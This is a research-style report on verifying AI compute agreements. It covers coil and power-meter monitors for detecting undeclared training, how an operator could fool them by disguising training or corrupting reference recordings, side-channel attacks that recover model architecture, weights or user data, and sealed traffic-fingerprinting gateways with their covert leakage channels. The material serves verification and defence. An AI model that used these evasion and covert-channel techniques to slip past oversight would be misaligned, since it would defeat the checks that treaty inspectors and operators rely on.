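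Kimpson also tested two programs that Gargiulo and Kulp had published, one fitted only to their ordinary traces and one fitted to their disguised traces as well. The first wrongly flagged only 2.4 percent of the declared prefill as training, but it missed all of the training that was hardest to tell apart from declared work. The second flagged all the declared prefill as training. Both experiments used the same model of chip and type of coil, although they took readings at different rates. These failures on similar equipment are a good reason not to assume that the 97 percent accuracy would carry over to another site.

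### When the recording is wrong

The recordings have to be complete and honest. If the inspector leaves out a declared workload altogether, the mistake is usually obvious from the monitor's alarms. When Kimpson left out the idle and prefill recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time.

Other errors give no warning. In one test, the recordings the program learned from contained no idle periods, but the recordings used to set the threshold did. The program rated idle as so unusual that the threshold rose far enough to let training through too. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work, so an inspector would have thought everything was fine.

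An operator could cause the same kind of failure deliberately by training while the inspector records. Kimpson added 18 stretches of training, 90 seconds in total, to the 340 stretches of declared work that set the threshold. The method then failed to detect the hardest form of hidden training, again without any alarm on declared work.

Inspectors can test the monitor by running known training and checking that the monitor flags it. Such a test exposed the first silent failure, because the broken monitor flagged only 0.17 percent of ordinary training. It would not have exposed the second, because the monitor with the corrupted threshold still flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary training while missing hidden training. Kimpson therefore recommends test runs that resemble declared work as closely as hidden training would. The inspector must also witness the original recordings and make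 sure the operator can't train during them, just as warhead inspectors need a template from a genuine weapon.

### What the operator has to allow

The operator has to declare its workloads, give the inspector temporary access to the chips to record those workloads, and leave the coil in place afterwards, but it doesn't have to hand over any files. The recording takes more than one visit. In one check, a reference made in about four minutes flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days, while the reference that worked well drew on recordings from several days.

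This would be a modest burden for a company that runs one model and rarely changes it. A large developer runs many models under varying loads, and would have to declare and record far more. Kimpson did not measure how quickly the recording work grows. A cloud company would have a different problem, since it may not know what its customers will run next week.

The declaration could also reveal proprietary information, since a full list of workloads, updated whenever one changes, could show a rival when a new model enters service. Witnessing the recordings could be even more intrusive, because an inspector can't easily rule out hidden training without learning what software the chip is running. The operator could limit the intrusion by loading the software in a form that both sides have checked beforehand, but the experiment didn't include such a procedure, and none of its recordings involved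 deception.

The experiment used one small model, with 168 million weights, on one chip. Meta's Llama 3.1 has about 2,400 times as many weights. Kimpson did not test whether the method can tell two versions of the same model apart. Versions with different weights that perform the same operations may draw nearly identical currents, so the method looks better suited to finding undeclared training than to confirming that an approved model is running.

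What counts as training may also become less clear. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may lose their distinct signatures as they converge. Reinforcement learning already mixes the two, but Gargiulo and Kulp did not record any reinforcement learning workloads, and neither did Kimpson.

### Measuring a whole building

A meter on a building's main supply would be much less intrusive than a coil on every chip. In October 2026, Kimpson, Baker and Graham published two papers on what such measurements could establish. The first, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, is about detecting a large training run from a data center's total power draw.

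One method looks for the repeated rise and fall in power draw that appears when thousands of chips compute and pause together. This pattern is hard to track because its frequency varies. A hot or faulty chip can slow the whole run for minutes or hours, and a test for one fixed frequency then loses the signal.

Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a solution from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. They divide five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. In every frame, they measure how far each frequency stands out from the typical level, which they call its contrast. A program then looks for the path through the frames that gives the highest score:

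score = (total contrast along the path − total size of the jumps between frames) ÷ number of frames

The path can follow a beat whose frequency drifts slowly, but sudden jumps lower its score. Inference produces strong fluctuations at many frequencies, so no smooth path can follow them for long. If the score exceeds a threshold, the program reports training. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that the program would wrongly report training in 1 percent of five-minute periods without a large training run.

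When the operator did not try to hide the training, the program detected at least 96 percent of training runs. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With only one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. The requirement is modest, but it rules out meters that report only hourly or monthly totals.

The researchers also tested eight ways of hiding a training run. Most had almost no effect. The most successful hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods. The program still caught 87 percent of the runs by combining the evidence from all the periods in a full day, with a false alarm on about one clean day in a thousand. In a small training experiment, hiding a run this way took 93 percent more computing to get the same result.

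#### What is simulated

Every building in these tests was simulated. The training part of the simulation uses Ko and Zhu's model from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), which draws on published measurements of chips and data centers. In that model, the high-power phase takes up 55 to 80 percent of each cycle. Kimpson and colleagues had to create the inference part themselves. They based its pattern on how inference services schedule their work, but chose the size of the fluctuations themselves and did not compare them with real measurements. If power draw during real inference fluctuates more regularly than they assumed, the false alarm rate could be much higher.

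Better data is hard to get because large cloud companies consider the loads of their facilities commercially sensitive and rarely disclose them, as Vercellino, Willard and colleagues explain in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026). The researchers measured AI jobs on H100 chips every tenth of a second and published the results, but they too had to use a model to scale these up to a whole facility. An inspector's meter would collect data that operators already treat as secret, even though it is less sensitive than a job log.

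Some evidence from real grids suggests that a workload's power cycle can be detected outside the data center. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a year of measurements by Dominion, a utility in Virginia. They included a cycle that repeated about every 2.5 seconds, which engineers first mistook for a stability problem and then traced to data center workloads. This frequency is within the range that Kimpson and colleagues search, but the measurements don't show how often their program would be right.

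#### Grid protection can remove the signal

The power swings that would help an inspector cause problems for utilities, and operators have good reasons to get rid of them. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that one American utility, Southern Company, limits a facility's power fluctuations to 10 megawatts across frequencies that include the inspectors' entire search range. A training run whose power draw swung between 35 and 7 megawatts every second would probably exceed that limit.

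Operators can already smooth their power draw. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that removed the visible training pulses from a very large cluster's power draw and reduced performance by less than 3 percent. *EasyRider* uses equipment in each rack to smooth the load, so that the power drawn from the grid changes gradually over tens of seconds. An honest operator could install either one to satisfy its utility and unintentionally remove the evidence that it was complying with the treaty.

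Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing the meter between the chips and any energy storage, where the load is still uneven. If the storage is inside the racks, the meter has to go there too, which loses much of the advantage of staying outside. Moving the meter doesn't help against software that makes the chips themselves draw steady power. The program that identifies workloads might still find traces of their rhythm, since it did well in simulations where the operator partly evened out the load. An agreement would probably need a rule about smoothing, which could bring inspectors into conflict with grid operators.

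The method can also mistake permitted work for training, because it detects only a regular cycle in power draw. Servers that only process prompts or work through a large batch of stored questions may have a similar cycle, and a chip's power controls can also produce one. Inspectors could keep a list of known harmless cycles at each site, but they would need access to the hardware to compile it, and an operator that knew the list could try to exploit it.

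Grid measurements might also help identify training spread over several sites. Chaudhary and colleagues propose comparing the power at different substations to see whether it rises and falls together. They calculate what share of the variation fits a single common pattern. For three equally variable sites, the share ranges from a third if they are unrelated to one if they move in perfect step. The method uses readings utilities already take every second, but they tested it only on a simulated grid and assumed that the shared disturbances last 10 to 30 seconds. If the beat repeats about once a second, as Kimpson and colleagues assume, readings taken once a second are too infrequent to follow it.

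### How much hidden computation a power reading can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so a meter might give inspectors an independent total to check a job log against. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how tightly the energy figure limits covert computation.

Operations don't all use the same amount of energy, so two very different amounts of work can use the same total energy. On an Nvidia A100, an older chip, each operation used between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format and to a lesser extent on the data.

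Suppose the inspector knows how much declared work there was and in which number format. The most hidden work that could escape notice is:

hidden operations = (declared operations × uncertainty in their energy cost + uncertainty in the chip's background energy use) ÷ energy per hidden operation

For declared work in a 16-bit format, the cost on the A100 was between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. The inspector has to allow for the higher figure, since an honest operator might reach it. If the real cost is the lower one, the difference could pay for hidden operations at 0.51 picojoules each. When declared work takes up 42 percent of the chip's capacity, this gives:

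0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.90

Uncertainty about the background energy adds 0.26, for a total of 1.16, so the reading can't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of what the chip could do in the declared format during the same period. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work may use a faster format. This is the worst case. If the declared work takes up more of the chip, less capacity is left for hidden work.

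Real schedules may not be able to reach that worst case, so Kimpson and colleagues also made pairs of runs that used the same amount of energy. One run did only the declared work, while the other also did hidden work equal to 41 percent of the chip's capacity. The true limit on hidden work for this chip is therefore between 41 and 116 percent of its capacity.

An inspector who knows more can get a tighter limit. Each row below adds to the one above it:

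| What the inspector knows or assumes | Hidden work that the reading can't rule out, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy, amount of declared work and its number format | 116% |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from running it again at the same clock speed and with similar use of memory | 34% |
| Any hidden work costs at least as much per operation as two realistic AI computations that Kimpson and colleagues measured | 7.1% |
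| The chip was warm and in use the whole time | 5.9% |

The second row requires the operator to disclose much more than a power reading. To run the work again, the inspector's computers need the operator's code, weights and data. The inspector must also know the chip's clock speed, because without it the limit goes back up to about 100 percent. Kimpson and colleagues know of no ready-to-use method for an inspector to establish the speed independently. The lower rows depend on the same information, so no inspector could obtain those limits today.

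Kimpson and colleagues took the energy figures from the chip's own counter and assumed that the declared work really ran. An external meter would have its own errors, and one measuring the whole building would also include the power used for cooling. The researchers did not extend their formula to many chips, where an operator could choose how to divide the work among them.

The earlier example still gives a rough guide. It had 20,000 chips running for 90 days, with a ceiling of about 1.6 × 10^26 operations and a cap of 10^26. If the A100 percentages applied, the demonstrated 41 percent would be about 6.4 × 10^25 hidden operations, as much as the large training run in that example. The worst case would be 1.8 × 10^26, well above the cap. With everything in the table, the hidden work could be no more than about 9 × 10^24 operations, or 9 percent of the cap, but by then the operator would have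 given its model to the inspector's computers.

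## What power, heat and radio signals reveal about a model

Measuring a chip's current can reveal more than whether the chip is training, even if the inspector never touches the operator's files. Security researchers have used such signals to study models they weren't supposed to see. In 2020, Hu and colleagues published DeepSniffer, a program that worked out a neural network's layers from signals such as memory traffic. Two years later, in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues recovered a network's structure with a cheap magnetic sensor at the chip's power cable, the same place an inspector would put a coil.

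A dishonest inspector would therefore have equipment in the right place from the start. The agreement entitles the inspector to know the type of workload, but the equipment could also expose the model's family, architecture or weights, or the text that users send and receive.

### Model family and architecture

A model family, such as Google's T5, is a group of models with a common design. A language model's architecture includes the number of layers, their width, and the number of attention heads, which are the parts of a layer that relate each word to the others. Many leading developers no longer publish these numbers.

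In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) recovered some details of a language model's architecture from the power and temperature readings that Nvidia's software gives to any user of a chip. They took seven readings a second for two minutes while an A40, a data center chip, ran one of eight public language models. A program trained on earlier recordings correctly identified which of four families the model belonged to 89 percent of the time on average. Half of the models were T5s, so always guessing T5 would have scored 50 percent. The program always got the number of attention heads right within the T5 family and the number of layers right within Meta's family. Running several other jobs on the same chip made little difference.

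The program only had to choose among models it had already recorded, the largest of which had about three billion weights. A developer's unreleased model would not be among them. A rival could record models of many sizes and look for the closest match, but Chaudhuri and colleagues did not test how well that would work.

Radio signals can reveal a model's design even if the attacker has never recorded that design before. A chip's clocks and voltage regulators emit radio waves whose strength changes with the traffic to and from memory, and each kind of layer produces its own pattern of traffic. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) picked up these waves through walls and from as far as six meters away, using a receiver that fits in a backpack. Their program identified the number and types of layers with 97.6 percent accuracy, and settings such as layer width with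 94.0 percent. But the experiments used five consumer graphics cards, and picking up the signals would be much harder in a hall where thousands of chips radiate at once from inside metal cabinets.

Knowing a model's architecture makes other attacks easier. An attacker can build a stand-in with the same design, find inputs that fool it, and try them on the original. Chaudhuri and colleagues did this with two image models, and the attack worked about 93 percent of the time.

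For a rival developer, the architecture is more useful in combination with what inspectors already know. The layers and widths largely determine the number of weights. An inspector enforcing a cap on training runs also has an estimate of the total operations, so the usual rule of six operations per weight and token gives the amount of training data. If a run took 6.2 × 10^25 operations and the sensor shows that the model has a trillion weights, then:

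6.2 × 10^25 ÷ (6 × 10^12) ≈ 10^13 tokens

The inspector now knows that the developer trained on about ten trillion tokens, a figure that the hardware method was supposed to keep secret. (The sum is less simple for models that use only some of their weights on each token.)

### Weights

An attacker usually needs to know a model's architecture and inputs to recover its weights from a physical signal. For each value that a given weight might have, the attacker predicts how the signal would vary from input to input. The value whose predictions best match the measurements is probably the right one. This method comes from attacks that recover secret encryption keys.

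In *Kraken* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues used it on the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI chips. They placed a probe directly above a small Nvidia Jetson chip, took 20 billion readings a second, and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network. Each weight took about 10,000 to 300,000 recordings, and the researchers set some inputs to zero to make the task easier.

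Horvath and colleagues also put an antenna one meter from an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer graphics card, with a pane of glass in between. The card was running a version of Meta's Llama with a billion weights. After two million recordings, they tried to find one weight in each of three parts of the model, assuming they already knew its seven neighbors. The right value ranked first among 5,106 candidates in one case and close to the top in the other two. They say the attack isn't yet practical. But a thief might not need every weight, because many companies adapt a public model by training a small set of additional weights, and only those would be secret.

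Three of the same researchers then helped write a more skeptical paper, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026). The team simulated an attacker with a perfect sensor and found that stealing a whole network is much harder than stealing a key, for two main reasons.

Rounding is one obstacle to recovering a model's weights. Chips store numbers with limited precision, so adding a small number to a large one may change nothing. For example, a calculator that keeps three digits gives 512 for both 512 + 0.3 and 512 + 0.4. As a network adds up its products, the running total tends to grow, and neighboring candidates for a weight more often give the same total, so the attacker can't tell which candidate is right.

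The other reason is that networks discard information. A network that recognizes cats turns thousands of different cat pictures into similar internal values by its last layers. An attacker needs varied values to separate one candidate from another, so the deeper layers are harder to recover. A cipher, by contrast, scrambles its data thoroughly at every step.

Recovering a standard encryption key took fewer than ten noise-free recordings in the simulation. For networks, Qaiss and colleagues also set the easier goal of making a copy that performs as well as the original, even if some of its weights are wrong. This took 5,000 recordings for a network with eight layers and 20,000 for one with eleven. For one with 21 layers, 200,000 recordings were not enough, and the computing for that attempt cost over $5,000.

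With noise at a level estimated from an earlier attack on a real chip, an attack using 12 million recordings recovered only 34 percent of the weights in one network's first layer and under 2 percent in its second.

In the eleven-layer network, the number of recordings needed at least doubled with each layer, from 500 for the second layer to 5,000 for the fifth. If it kept doubling, a 96-layer model like GPT-3 would need about 10^31 recordings. Nobody has shown that the pattern continues that far, but Qaiss and colleagues doubt that their techniques would work on such large models.

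The simulation doesn't settle the question for data centers. It was designed for devices such as cameras and drones, used small image networks, and treated the signal from each weight as separate. A data center chip processes many users' requests together, and an outsider doesn't know what those users typed. Both facts should make theft harder than in the simulation.

An inspector would, however, have much more time than an ordinary attacker, because a compliance sensor stays in place for months. If a chip produces 50 tokens a second, it runs through the whole model 4.3 million times a day, so the sensor could collect two million recordings in about 11 hours. The inspector could also supply known inputs by signing up as a customer, although the chip would process them along with other people's. An operator therefore can't rely on an attack needing many recordings, and limiting the sensor's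 speed is a better protection.

### Prompts and outputs

In October 2026, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues recovered words from a language model's electromagnetic signal (*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*). They held a probe against the processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer the size of a bank card, while it ran a Llama model with a billion weights. They made about 2,400 recordings for each of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "depression." Their program could then tell from a single new recording, with 97.2 percent accuracy, which of the 50 words the model had produced.

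It did much worse with words it hadn't learned. A second program, which ranked all 128,256 tokens in the model's vocabulary, put the right one among its top 100 guesses 67 percent of the time but never among the top five. That is too imprecise to transcribe a conversation, but it may be enough to reveal the subject.

Alhalawani and colleagues also reconstructed prompts, and got the key word right in 88.7 percent of 1,024 attempts. But every prompt asked the model to say "hello" and then one other word, and only that word changed. They also fixed the processor's speed, used an electronic trigger to line up the recordings, and left AI chips for future work.

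*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) is more worrying for data centers because it used a data center chip and a slow sensor. Some recent models compress the earlier part of a conversation into a fixed-size block of numbers and reuse it for later requests. The study showed that this block can leak information. On an Nvidia A100 divided between users, an attacker with an ordinary account who could see only the whole chip's power use inferred another user's age, even though the measured requests contained only public text.

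The leak is possible because the model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, known as experts. What the model retains from the conversation affects which experts it uses, and that changes how much power it draws. The attacker needed to know the model, practice on users whose ages were known, and repeat public requests in the victim's session. The users were synthetic. An inspector with only a sensor couldn't repeat requests, but one working with someone inside the cloud service might be able to.

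### Whether a slower sensor would protect the model

These experiments used very different equipment, so the table compares how fast each sensor was and how much it had to record. The first two rows show what inspectors need, and the others show what attackers have used.

| Study | What it found out | Sensor | Readings per second | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Training, inference or other work | Coil on an H200's power cable | 38,000 are enough | One, of five seconds |
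| Rahman and Tajdari | Training or not | Telemetry from nine types of chip | 1 | One, of up to a minute |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Family, layers and attention heads of known models | Telemetry from an A40 | 7 | One, of two minutes |
| Fu and colleagues | A user's age | Power telemetry from an A100 | Tens at most | Many repeated requests |
| Xiao and colleagues | Architecture of unknown models | Antenna up to 6 m from consumer cards | 8 million | 141,000 runs in the whole experiment |
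| Alhalawani and colleagues | Words | Probe on a Raspberry Pi | About 500 million | One, after learning from about 2,400 per word |
| Horvath and colleagues | 288 weights | Probe on a Jetson | 20 billion | 10,000 to 300,000 per weight |
| Horvath and colleagues | Single weights, with neighbors known | Antenna 1 m from an RTX 4090 | 4 million | 2 million |

A slow sensor seems unlikely to reveal a model's weights. The probe that recovered 288 weights took about half a million times as many readings per second as Gargiulo and Kulp need. The antenna took readings more slowly, but it was tuned to radio waves at about 2,600 MHz, and the coil picks up nothing above 30 MHz. Qaiss and colleagues also think the power readings a chip reports may be too coarse to extract weights.

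Output words are probably safe too, since the Raspberry Pi attack took about 13,000 times as many readings per second as the coil needs. But the age experiment suggests that some user data may not be safe. Gargiulo and Kulp note that chip telemetry updates only tens of times a second, but that rate was enough for Fu and colleagues.

A model's architecture is the hardest proprietary information to protect. Chaudhuri and colleagues needed seven readings a second to identify it, thousands of times fewer than the coil takes and only a few more than Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry. An inspector who gets enough telemetry to recognize training may therefore also be able to recognize a familiar model.

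Chaudhuri and colleagues relied on differences in models' average power and in how quickly they heated the chip. The coil may leak less of this information, because it can't register changes slower than 34 cycles a second and Gargiulo and Kulp's program ignores the signal's overall strength. But the coil could pick up other clues, such as the rhythm of a model's layers. A model with 80 layers that writes 50 tokens a second runs through 4,000 layers a second, which is well within the band the inspectors use, below 20,000 cycles a second. On the Raspberry Pi, the recording plainly showed the model's 16 main layers.

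None of these studies measured both detection and leakage on the same sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp tested how well their program recognizes training, but not whether the coil's signal also reveals which model is running. They published their recordings, which cover 17 models, so other researchers could at least check whether a program can tell those models apart, and whether it still can after removing the faster part of the signal.

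If power, heat or radio signals can reveal a model's design, they could also help inspectors check that an operator was running the approved model and not one with a different design.

### Filters, averages and alarms

The simplest protection is a filter that removes fast changes before the sensor digitizes the signal. Taking fewer readings isn't enough, because if a chip repeats a calculation many times, an engineer can combine slow readings from different moments in the cycle to rebuild the fast signal. The operator should be able to examine the filter, since the coil in the experiment could pick up changes far faster than the inspectors needed.

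Filtering reduces accuracy only slightly when the operator is honest. Gargiulo and Kulp's accuracy fell from about 97 percent at 9.8 million readings a second to about 95 percent at 38,000 readings a second, a rate that captures changes up to 19,000 cycles a second. But they tested the slower rates only on ordinary workloads, not on disguised training.

The extra rule that caught the hardest disguise might not work with such a filter. The rule detects the short dip in power when a training program updates the weights, and it has to distinguish this dip from idle time. It does this partly by the idle chip's fast electrical noise, including a tone at 500,000 cycles a second. A filter at 20,000 cycles a second would remove that tone and much of the noise. Inspectors would then need another way to recognize idle time, or have to accept that they might miss some disguised training.

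A much lower limit might protect the architecture better. The phases of training differ most clearly below 200 cycles a second, and a filter that cut off everything above that would remove the 4,000-a-second rhythm in the example. Gargiulo and Kulp give no accuracy figure for a limit that low. The filtered signal would still reveal the length of each training step, which might tell an attacker something about the size of the model.

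Adding random noise gives weaker protection than filtering, because an inspector can average it out over repeated measurements. Averaging *n* measurements reduces the noise in proportion to 1/√*n*, so a million measurements reduce it a thousandfold. Horvath and colleagues averaged 500 recordings for each input in their antenna experiment.

Another possibility is to measure many chips together and report only the total. This works best for inference, because the chips' irregular signals blur together. In a large training run the chips work in step, so the total may preserve clues to the architecture along with the rhythm that inspectors want. The drawback is that a few chips doing forbidden training would not show up in the total.

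The operator could instead insist that the recordings never leave the site. A sealed box would analyze the signal and show inspectors only an alarm, like the information barriers designed for warheads. In principle the box could detect just as much, because the program inside can use the full signal. But if an alarm is false, inspectors have no recording to examine, and they can't search old data when someone discovers a new disguise. They might also fail to notice that a monitor has stopped working, as Kimpson's did in two tests. The two sides could keep the recordings on site in a container that neither can open alone, much as the reference photographs of centrifuge piping stay at the plant.

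A monitor that only raises an alarm can still leak secrets if someone has tampered with it. Kimpson's monitor outputs a yes-or-no result every second, or 86,400 a day. At that rate, leaking a trillion weights at two bytes each would take about 500,000 years. But the number of layers, their width and the number of attention heads could be encoded in perhaps 30 results, which would take half a minute. If the monitor reported once a day instead, the same leak would take a month and require a suspicious number of false alarms. Inspectors would learn of a violation up to a day late, which hardly matters for a training run that lasts months.

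Radio signals need separate protection, because an inspector could carry a receiver on an ordinary visit. Horvath and colleagues say that metal shielding would stop leaks at a distance. The shielding wouldn't interfere with a coil inside the enclosure. The metal cages that Scher and Thiergart proposed to prevent hidden radio links would also provide this shielding.

Chip makers can also restrict who sees telemetry. After Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their attack, Nvidia replied that operators should turn telemetry off for sensitive uses, including on chips shared between customers. Linux developers restricted access to a similar power reading on ordinary processors after researchers used it to recover encryption keys. But turning telemetry off would disable Rahman and Tajdari's method of detecting training. Under an agreement, the readings could go only to the inspectors' monitor.

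Operators could also change the computation itself. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest keeping several versions of a model that behave alike but have different designs, and switching between them at random. Alhalawani and colleagues suggest shuffling the order of the calculations. These methods would make a model harder to recognize, but they would make honest work look less like the recordings that inspectors use for comparison. The operator would also have to declare each extra version and get it approved.

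## Sealed records of network traffic

An inspector with a coil has to infer what a chip is doing from a physical trace, which may also expose the model's design. Another approach is to record every byte that enters or leaves the machines, but leave the records with the operator. The inspector receives only a cryptographic fingerprint of each record, and can later ask the operator to account for a few of the records.

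The fingerprint comes from a hash function, a public calculation that turns any file into a short number. A common one, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes whether the file is an email or two terabytes of weights. Nobody knows a practical way to reverse the calculation or to find a second file with the same fingerprint. An operator that has handed over a fingerprint therefore can't later swap the record for a more innocent-looking one without being caught.

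### Snapshots of a training run

The idea of using commitments to police AI training goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally log a fingerprint of the weights in their memory. The operator would keep a full record of each training run, including the data, code and saved copies of the model.

An inspector would then collect the logs from a random sample of chips. For each fingerprint, the operator would have to provide the matching weights and show that a declared training run produced them. The inspector could check this by rerunning a short segment of the training. If the operator had secretly trained another model, some fingerprints would match nothing in its declared runs.

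The log is vulnerable because the operator's own chips write it. Baker and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of commercial chips, and that manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Some later designs therefore move the recording from the chips to the cables.

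### Recording on the cables

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes such a system in detail. The paper is a working draft from MIRI, published partly so that engineers and security experts would point out its mistakes.

The operator isolates a group of chips, perhaps a few hundred if they only run inference, so that data can enter or leave only through monitored cables. Each cable has a network tap, a device that copies the passing traffic. The tap divides the traffic into blocks, computes a fingerprint of each block, and sends the fingerprints to the inspector. Nobody can reprogram the tap, and it does not interpret the traffic, so a hacker has little to attack. The operator keeps the traffic itself in readable form.

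Later, the inspector picks some fingerprints at random. The operator must feed the matching records into a sealed group of computers in its own data center. These computers rerun the work, check it against the treaty's rules, and release an answer in a format both sides have agreed on. The records never leave the building, even in encrypted form.

Random challenges work for the same reason as random checks of chips. If about 3,000 randomly chosen records all pass, inspectors can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.1 percent are false, however many records there are. Cankaya adds that a state that wants to cheat while appearing to comply has to escape detection every time.

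Even a small share of requests can be a large number. In the draft's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips handles about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1 percent is 17 million. Checking 3,000 requests a day would soon expose an operator running a forbidden service on a large scale, but would almost certainly miss a single user asking for help with a pathogen.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee of a bank asks a chatbot to summarize a loan contract.

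| What happens | What the operator sees | What the inspector sees |
|---|---|---|
| The request reaches the chips, and the summary goes back over the same cable. The tap copies both, mixed with other customers' traffic. | Everything | Nothing |
| The tap computes a fingerprint of each block of traffic. | The fingerprints, which it checks against its own copy of the traffic | The fingerprints and when they arrived |
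| The operator stores the contract and the summary, with an index of which fingerprints belong to which request. | Everything | At most a general label, such as "reply" or "file download" |
| Weeks later, the inspector happens to pick a fingerprint that covers the summary. | Which fingerprint the inspector picked | The same |
| The operator puts the record into the sealed computers, which run the model on the contract again. They check that the model is on the approved list and that the use is allowed. | The material it put in | Nothing, although the inspector's own machine processes the contract and the weights |
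| The sealed computers compare their conclusions and release an answer if they agree. | The answer | The answer |

The people on the inspecting side receive only fingerprints, but the fifth row shows that a machine they supplied handles the contract in plain text. The bank's privacy depends on preventing that machine from leaking anything out of the room, so Cankaya wants the sealed computers guarded much more strictly than the data hall. Preventing small leaks from a whole hall would be very difficult, but the sealed computers might fill only three racks.

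### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

Nobody can yet certify that a complex chip has no hidden functions. Researchers have sabotaged chips by altering only the traces of other elements in the silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust for warhead inspections, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

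Under this design, each side therefore needs to trust only its own electronics, and the parts that both must trust contain none. The most important of these parts is the optical splitter, which is made by fusing two glass fibers so that light entering one continues down both. Either side can examine the splitter under a microscope.

The inspector's tap sends its fingerprints through a splitter, so the operator receives a copy of everything the inspector receives. Since the operator also has the original traffic, it can compute the fingerprints itself and would notice any extra data.

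A rigged tap could still hide a message in the timing or color of the light. To prevent this, the operator passes the signal through its own relay, which converts the light to an electrical signal and back, then sends it on at different times. But the relay might alter the fingerprints, so a second splitter returns its output to the inspector's tap for comparison.

The sealed computers come in at least three sets, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Every set receives the same material, and nothing leaves unless their answers match, so a single sabotaged set can block an answer but not change it. The sets need different hardware and software, because a shared flaw could let an attacker corrupt them all.

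Rerunning a large model requires fast AI chips, which neither side may be able to vouch for. Cankaya proposes giving such a chip the inputs but not the output that the operator claims, so that a sabotaged chip can't fake a match. A much simpler processor then compares the chip's output with the claimed one.

None of this helps if the operator has a cable or radio link that bypasses the taps. Guards, cameras and sensors would have to rule out such links, and inspectors would have to check the equipment regularly.

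### A gateway for the whole data center

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) applies the same principle where a data center connects to the outside world. Its "Secure Gateway Device" is meant to prevent an operator from getting the results of a secret job out without leaving a record. It doesn't stop the operator from running the job inside.

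Fingerprints alone can't do this, because some parts of network traffic are arbitrary, and running the work again wouldn't reproduce them. Each packet of data has a header with port numbers and other fields that the sender can often choose freely. A sender can convey one bit by choosing between port 5000 and port 5001. At 1,000 requests a second, that adds up to about 10 megabytes a day. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries as little information as possible.

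A side that chose the random numbers alone could hide a message in them, so both sides contribute. Each side's device first commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them. The result is unpredictable if at least one side chose at random, and the commitments stop either side from changing its number after seeing the other's.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the labor. They also estimate the cost of storing a year of records for 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. Chatbot services often send each token in its own message of about 200 bytes, so the operator would have to keep:

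200 million tokens per second × 200 bytes × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10^18 bytes

This would fill 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes each. At €500 a drive, the drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data center. The estimate is deliberately high, since most of the 200 bytes is formatting that the operator could reconstruct. But it doesn't include the cost of guards, installation or the sealed computers.

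It also covers only traffic at the edge of the data center, which most of the traffic in a training run never reaches. By Baker and colleagues' figures, the links between servers carry on the order of 100 gigabytes a second, so a tap on them could fill a one-terabyte drive about every ten seconds. Taps there would have to record a random sample or process the data immediately. The alternative is to treat the whole training cluster as one sealed unit and monitor only what crosses its boundary, but inspectors would then depend more on rerunning parts of the training.

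### Running the work again

A matching fingerprint proves that the operator supplied the traffic the tap recorded, but not that the declared model produced the reply. To establish that, the sealed computers run the model on the same request and compare its output with the recorded reply.

The results may differ slightly even if the operator is honest, because chips round numbers and the order of addition can change the total. On a three-digit calculator, adding 0.4 to 512 twice gives 512, but adding the two 0.4s together first gives 513. An AI chip may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it handles at once, and this occasionally changes a word in the output.

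Cankaya would have operators record everything that affects the order: the type of chip, the exact weights, the software, how the model is divided among chips, and how many requests the chips handle together. Only the last item changes from moment to moment during inference, and it is a single number. With this information, a computer of a different type can reproduce the original result exactly.

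If an inspector tolerated small differences, the operator could hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one published checking method would leave room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. A busy cluster of 200,000 chips could send out 40 megabits a second this way, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. They consider this by far the largest leak that would remain with the gateway in place.

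Training can be checked in a similar way. Baker and colleagues describe an inspector who picks two consecutive checkpoints at random and repeats the training between them on trusted machines. The inspector supplies and secures these machines, while the operator watches how they are used and limits what information leaves. If the operator's declaration is true, the repeated training should approximately reproduce the second checkpoint.

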